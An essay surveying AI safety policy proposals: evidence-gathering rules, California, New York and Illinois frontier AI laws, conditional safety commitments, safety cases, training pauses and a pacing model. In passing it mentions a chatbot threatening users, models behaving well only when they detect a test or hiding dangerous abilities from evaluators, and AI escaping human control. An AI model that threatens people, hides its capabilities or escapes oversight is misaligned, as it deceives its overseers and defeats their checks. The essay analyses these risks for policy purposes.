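In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) distinguish rules about what developers may do with AI (substantive regulation) from rules about how they go about it (process regulation). Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that a poor understanding of the risks can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is also a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules produce the missing evidence.

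They list 15 goals for such rules. Developers of the most advanced models would have to do the following, among other things:

- register each model with the government, even if they do not plan to release it
- assess its risks, and have an independent party assess them too
- report how much computing power they use and where it is
- document any procedures they have for shutting a system down
- report serious incidents promptly

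Governments would also protect employees who report violations, and courts could compare a company's records with those of its competitors.

These measures could apply to an AI built on principles that nobody has thought of yet, as long as officials can tell which developers the rules cover. Casper and colleagues would use cost or compute thresholds to identify those developers. Such thresholds are crude, but a company that registers unnecessarily only loses some time on paperwork. Casper and colleagues compared seven governments in February 2025 and found that the European Union fully met nine of the 15 goals. Britain and the United States each met one, by having a government institute that studies AI risks.

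Companies have reasons to keep evidence of danger to themselves. In February 2023 Microsoft launched a chatbot, Bing Chat, that threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it. Lawyers advise companies against writing dangers down, because an engineer's email warning a supervisor could lose the company a lawsuit. Casper and colleagues want to reverse this incentive by requiring every developer to document its risks. A court could then compare the documents, and a company that had documented little would look careless.

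Their historical examples come from industries that demanded more evidence to avoid regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer wrote that the science of climate change was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". S. J. Green, a head of research at British American Tobacco, helped run the company's campaign of denial and later turned against it. He called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay".

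These precedents are weaker evidence about AI than Casper and colleagues suggest. By 1965 large studies had already linked smoking to lung cancer, whereas nobody has comparable evidence that AI will escape human control. A demand for more evidence can therefore be honest in the case of AI even if the same demand could be dishonest in the case of tobacco. The precedents are more useful for showing that companies can hold evidence the public lacks. Fossil fuel companies had internal reports predicting severe harm while they told the public that the science was unsettled. A duty to disclose those reports would have helped even if nobody had yet known what else to do.

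Casper and colleagues were answering 17 researchers, led by Rishi Bommasani, who argued in 2024 that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. Five of the 17 had ties to AI companies that the article did not list, which is a reason to check their argument but does not refute it. Bommasani's group has since made more specific proposals, and the two sides now agree on a good deal. Both want companies to disclose more about their safety practices, outsiders to test the models, and someone to track harm after release.

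The two groups still disagree about testing models before release, which Bommasani's would encourage with incentives and Casper's would require. Bommasani's group also wants governments to focus on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. That standard is sensible for deciding whether chatbots help criminals, but it is less helpful for loss of control, because no earlier technology posed that danger and so there is no baseline for comparison.

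The observatory that Finkelstein proposed would need data on how people use AI, reports of incidents and near misses, and a direct route to bodies that can order changes to a system or restrict its use. Reports of near misses are especially valuable because officials could act on them before anyone is hurt. But companies are unlikely to hand over these records unless a law makes them, so the observatory needs an early rule of the kind that Casper and colleagues propose. The remaining dispute is whether officials may limit AI before the first near miss. Finkelstein would have them wait, while Casper and colleagues call poor understanding a legitimate but not necessarily decisive reason to wait.

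The observatory is useful only if somebody acts quickly on what it finds. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, doubts that governments are set up to do so. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Monitoring also has to be backed by penalties. Anthropic has voluntarily let outside evaluators in, which Amodei has likened to the supervision of banks. Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank regulators are effective only because the government can punish a bank that ignores them.

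### What three American states require

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047, saying that the state's approach had to be based on "empirical evidence and science". A year later he signed SB 53, which is mostly about collecting evidence.

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the law requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and that it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and is similar, but adds an annual independent audit from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls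 the audit requirement a first for a state law.

The incident reports, audits and whistleblower protections are all meant to provide evidence, and none of the three laws prescribes a design. A safety framework is partly evidence, since people can read what a company plans to do, and partly a commitment, since California can fine a company for not following its own framework. But the company writes the framework, so it could comply by following a mediocre one.

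People who accept the experiment-first argument have little reason to object to these measures. People who fear loss of control have more reason, because a report due within 72 hours is of little use if nobody can switch the system off. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, or 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of the smallest company the law covers. Audits are more promising because an auditor can find a fault before it causes an incident, but Illinois will not require them until 2028.

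### Promises that depend on a test result

Companies' safety frameworks usually contain conditional commitments of the form "if we find in testing that our model can do X, we will put safeguard Y in place". Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, gives the example of a model that could advise an amateur on making a biological weapon as well as an expert could. Its developer would have to make sure that even determined users could not get this advice, and that terrorists could not steal the model.

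People who disagree about the danger can still agree to add a safeguard if tests find a dangerous ability. A sceptic who thinks the ability will never appear expects to pay only for the tests. The condition for adding the safeguard applies to any design because it describes what an AI can do, but the safeguard itself may depend on the design. A company can restrict access to any model, but engineers have to know something about how a model works to make it reliably refuse a request.

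Governments use similar commitments against floods. A storm barrier near Rotterdam closes when computers predict that the water will rise about three metres above normal. This works because engineers know which water level would flood the city. Nobody knows which test score means an AI is dangerous, so whoever writes the commitment has to guess both that score and how much warning people will need.

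Suppose that a company tests its models every three months and would need six months to build the safeguard. It then has to set the trigger at a level that models reach at least nine months before they become dangerous. If the ability doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(9/4), or about 4.8, in nine months, so the trigger should be at about a fifth of the dangerous level. If progress then speeds up and the ability doubles every two months, models go from the trigger to the dangerous level in only four and a half months. A model that reaches the trigger just after a test could go unnoticed for three of those months, which would leave the company six weeks to build the safeguard.

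Conditional commitments avoid the argument about whether the danger is real, but people still have to agree on the tests. Those who choose a trigger are forecasting AI progress, which forecasters have mostly underestimated. They also have to think of the dangerous ability in advance, and a model that recognises the test may not reveal that ability.

The company usually wins that argument because it chooses its own tests and can change them when a result is inconvenient. Legislators lack the technical knowledge to write the tests themselves, and tests fixed in law would soon be out of date. Legislators could instead require companies to make commitments and keep them, and let independent experts revise the tests.

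### Making the developer argue that a system is safe

Since the 1990s, operators of British offshore oil platforms have had to submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the platform is safe enough. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) describes the equivalent for AI. Before a company deploys a model, it has to convince outside auditors that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. If the company fails to convince them, it has to halt development until it has dealt with their concerns. The government does not have to know what makes a design safe, because this rule leaves that to the developer, who is in the best position to find out.

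In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues described the main arguments a developer could use to show that its system is safe. The developer can argue that the system is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it if it tried, or that it would not try. Good tests can support the first argument, but it stops working as models improve. The second depends on the safeguards being stronger than the system. The third is the hardest to support, because a model may behave well only when it detects signs of a test. Westover thinks that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe.

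If Westover is right, the rule is for now a ban on such models, and critics can fairly insist that its supporters defend it as one. Unlike an ordinary ban, it ends without a new law as soon as somebody can make the argument. For that to be possible, the auditors have to accept some level of risk. Gan cites the AI Futures Project's example of 1 percent existential risk per company per month. Even at that level, if three companies each ran the risk for a year, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 30 percent.

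Westover worries more about easy approval than about a hidden ban. The arguments would be complicated, auditors would have no agreed principles for judging them, and there would be great pressure to keep building. Westover therefore expects companies to continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Westover also objects that a check before deployment comes too late, like a plan to drive towards a cliff and brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may find that the brakes are weaker than expected.

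In *Why we should regulate AI before development*, Janků proposes requiring safety guarantees before a company starts to build certain systems. Thieves could steal a dangerous model that its developer never meant to release, and anyone who gets hold of a model can remove its safeguards with further training for as little as $200. But before development there is no model to examine, so the developer would have to argue from theory and from older models. Supporters of the experiment-first argument will say that nobody can do this, and for very capable AI that seems true at present.

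A compromise is to repeat the check as evidence accumulates. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines a law under which companies would assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it and again when they start using it internally. The government could block either step or the public release. At each step, the company would have more evidence about the actual model than at the last. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) expects disputed judgment calls under any such law, but prefers them to letting companies weigh the risks of their own products.

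### Buying time

In the same essay, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model. Pretraining is the first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage. The delay is at least six weeks, from November to January, and is mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and protect it against theft. No incident prompted it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical employees are moving from work on more capable models to alignment.

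Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, reports a much smaller effect on safety. The group's modelling suggests that the postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic continues its research in the meantime, so it can use much of what it learns when training starts.

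The group has made similar estimates for stronger measures. Under a waiting period, a company must wait after building a new model before using it for AI research. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day wait, and Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) instead proposes moving computing power from capabilities research to serving customers and safety research.

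| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Postponing one training run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| Waiting period of 14 days for every new model | 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research; 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months; 3.5 to 5 months |
| Moving computing power away from capabilities research, with a 15 percent cap | About a year until the "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves itself |

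These estimates are very uncertain, come from people who want a much longer slowdown, and cover only one of the possible benefits. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its next model hard to steal, the delay may be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same day.

The case for delaying AI development does not require knowing the design, but it does depend on what rivals would do. Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He therefore thinks the United States should pause its AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) calls it a blunder to halt progress and later resume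 from a worse position. The dispute is largely about how China would react, which nobody can learn by experimenting on an AI.

### A model of ceilings and deadlines

Gan calculates that safety research would take 17 of the 30 months available. This is based on a model of the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms the best human experts at virtually all intellectual work. At full speed, this period would last 18 months.

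Let *F* be the capability of the best model, *v* the speed at which *F* increases, and *S* the stock of safety knowledge. The danger per month is

[*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*)*v*] × e^(−*S*).

The first term, *h*(*F*), is the danger of having a model of that capability in the world for a month. The second is the danger of moving on to a stronger model that nobody yet understands. A pause removes the second term while it lasts, but the danger from the existing model remains. Each increase of 0.69 in safety knowledge, *S*, halves both terms.

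A regulator wants to guarantee that the danger will never exceed a fixed monthly ceiling and that no milestone will arrive more than 12 months late, so that a rival cannot take the lead. Gan proves that a simple policy can meet both conditions if safety research is productive enough. The company first puts all its computing power into safety for a year, then follows its original full-speed development schedule exactly one year late.

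The second part needs only a small share of the company's computing power, because that power is assumed to double every six months. After a year the company has four times as much, so capabilities research that would have needed half of its computers now needs only an eighth, and the other seven-eighths can continue to work on safety.

Both promises hold under this policy if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as the scenario assumes. Every policy fails below 57 percent, and nobody knows whether any policy would work between 57 and 69 percent. At 69 percent, the chance of catastrophe over the whole period is 8 percent under this policy, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the original scenario.

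The sceptic on LessWrong would probably want the year of safety research to come later, when there are stronger models to study. Gan examines this with a 12-month pause that moves capabilities research to safety. In the basic scenario, the company does best to pause at once, which cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. If research becomes three times as productive on the strongest models, and half of what researchers learn from early models no longer applies to later ones, the best time to start is after about nine months. But waiting until then lowers the risk only slightly, to 27 percent from the 30 percent left by starting at once. By the last weeks of the 18 months, the existing model is so dangerous that a pause adds more risk than it removes.

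The figures depend on judgments that Gan took from the AI Futures Project. Gan calculated the productivity of safety research from one of them, that a safety regime lasting about a year would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. We can therefore use the model only to calculate what follows if the AI Futures Project is right about how well safety research works, not to find out whether it works. Gan also reports that the result about productivity does not change if the risk at full speed is 5 or 10 percent instead of 75, provided the regulator lowers the ceiling to match.

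The assumption about computing power is harder to accept. Under this policy, the company's computing power would continue to quadruple every year, and somebody would have to pay for those computers while customers received no service for 30 months. If research is as productive as the scenario assumes, the company could follow a gentler version of the policy, spending seven and a half months on safety first, and customers would lose 4.1 percent of the value of five years' service.

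### Should a policy help whatever the risk is?

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* offers one test for choosing among measures like these, which is whether a policy is "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". Incident reports probably pass, because they also expose ordinary faults, such as a model that leaks private data. Protecting software against hackers passes easily, since people attack software with or without AI. A year's delay fails, because if the risk is negligible, it only postpones the benefits.

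Strictly applied, the test requires a policy to be worth adopting even if AI posed no risk of extinction, so that risk plays no part in the decision. Fire insurance fails the same test, since it is a waste of money for a house that cannot burn, but people are sensible to buy it.

A reader replied that policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. Taken literally, this adds little, because a measure worth having at negligible risk is normally worth having at high risk too. (An exception would be a reporting law that gives false comfort and so delays a stricter limit.) The reply matters more if "helpful" means "good enough". If the risk is high, the three state laws would still be useful, but they would not stop a company from building a system that nobody could control.

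A more reasonable test would favour measures that cost little if the danger is imaginary and help a lot if it is real. Preparing to slow down, without yet doing so, may be one of them. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Governments will have paid for some unnecessary tools if the danger proves negligible, but they will not have to invent a way to slow down during an emergency if it proves serious. They still have to get the details right. Leicht complains that no one yet knows what pacing would mean in practice, and Shengjia Zhao, who endorsed the statement, warns that a bad implementation could make things worse.
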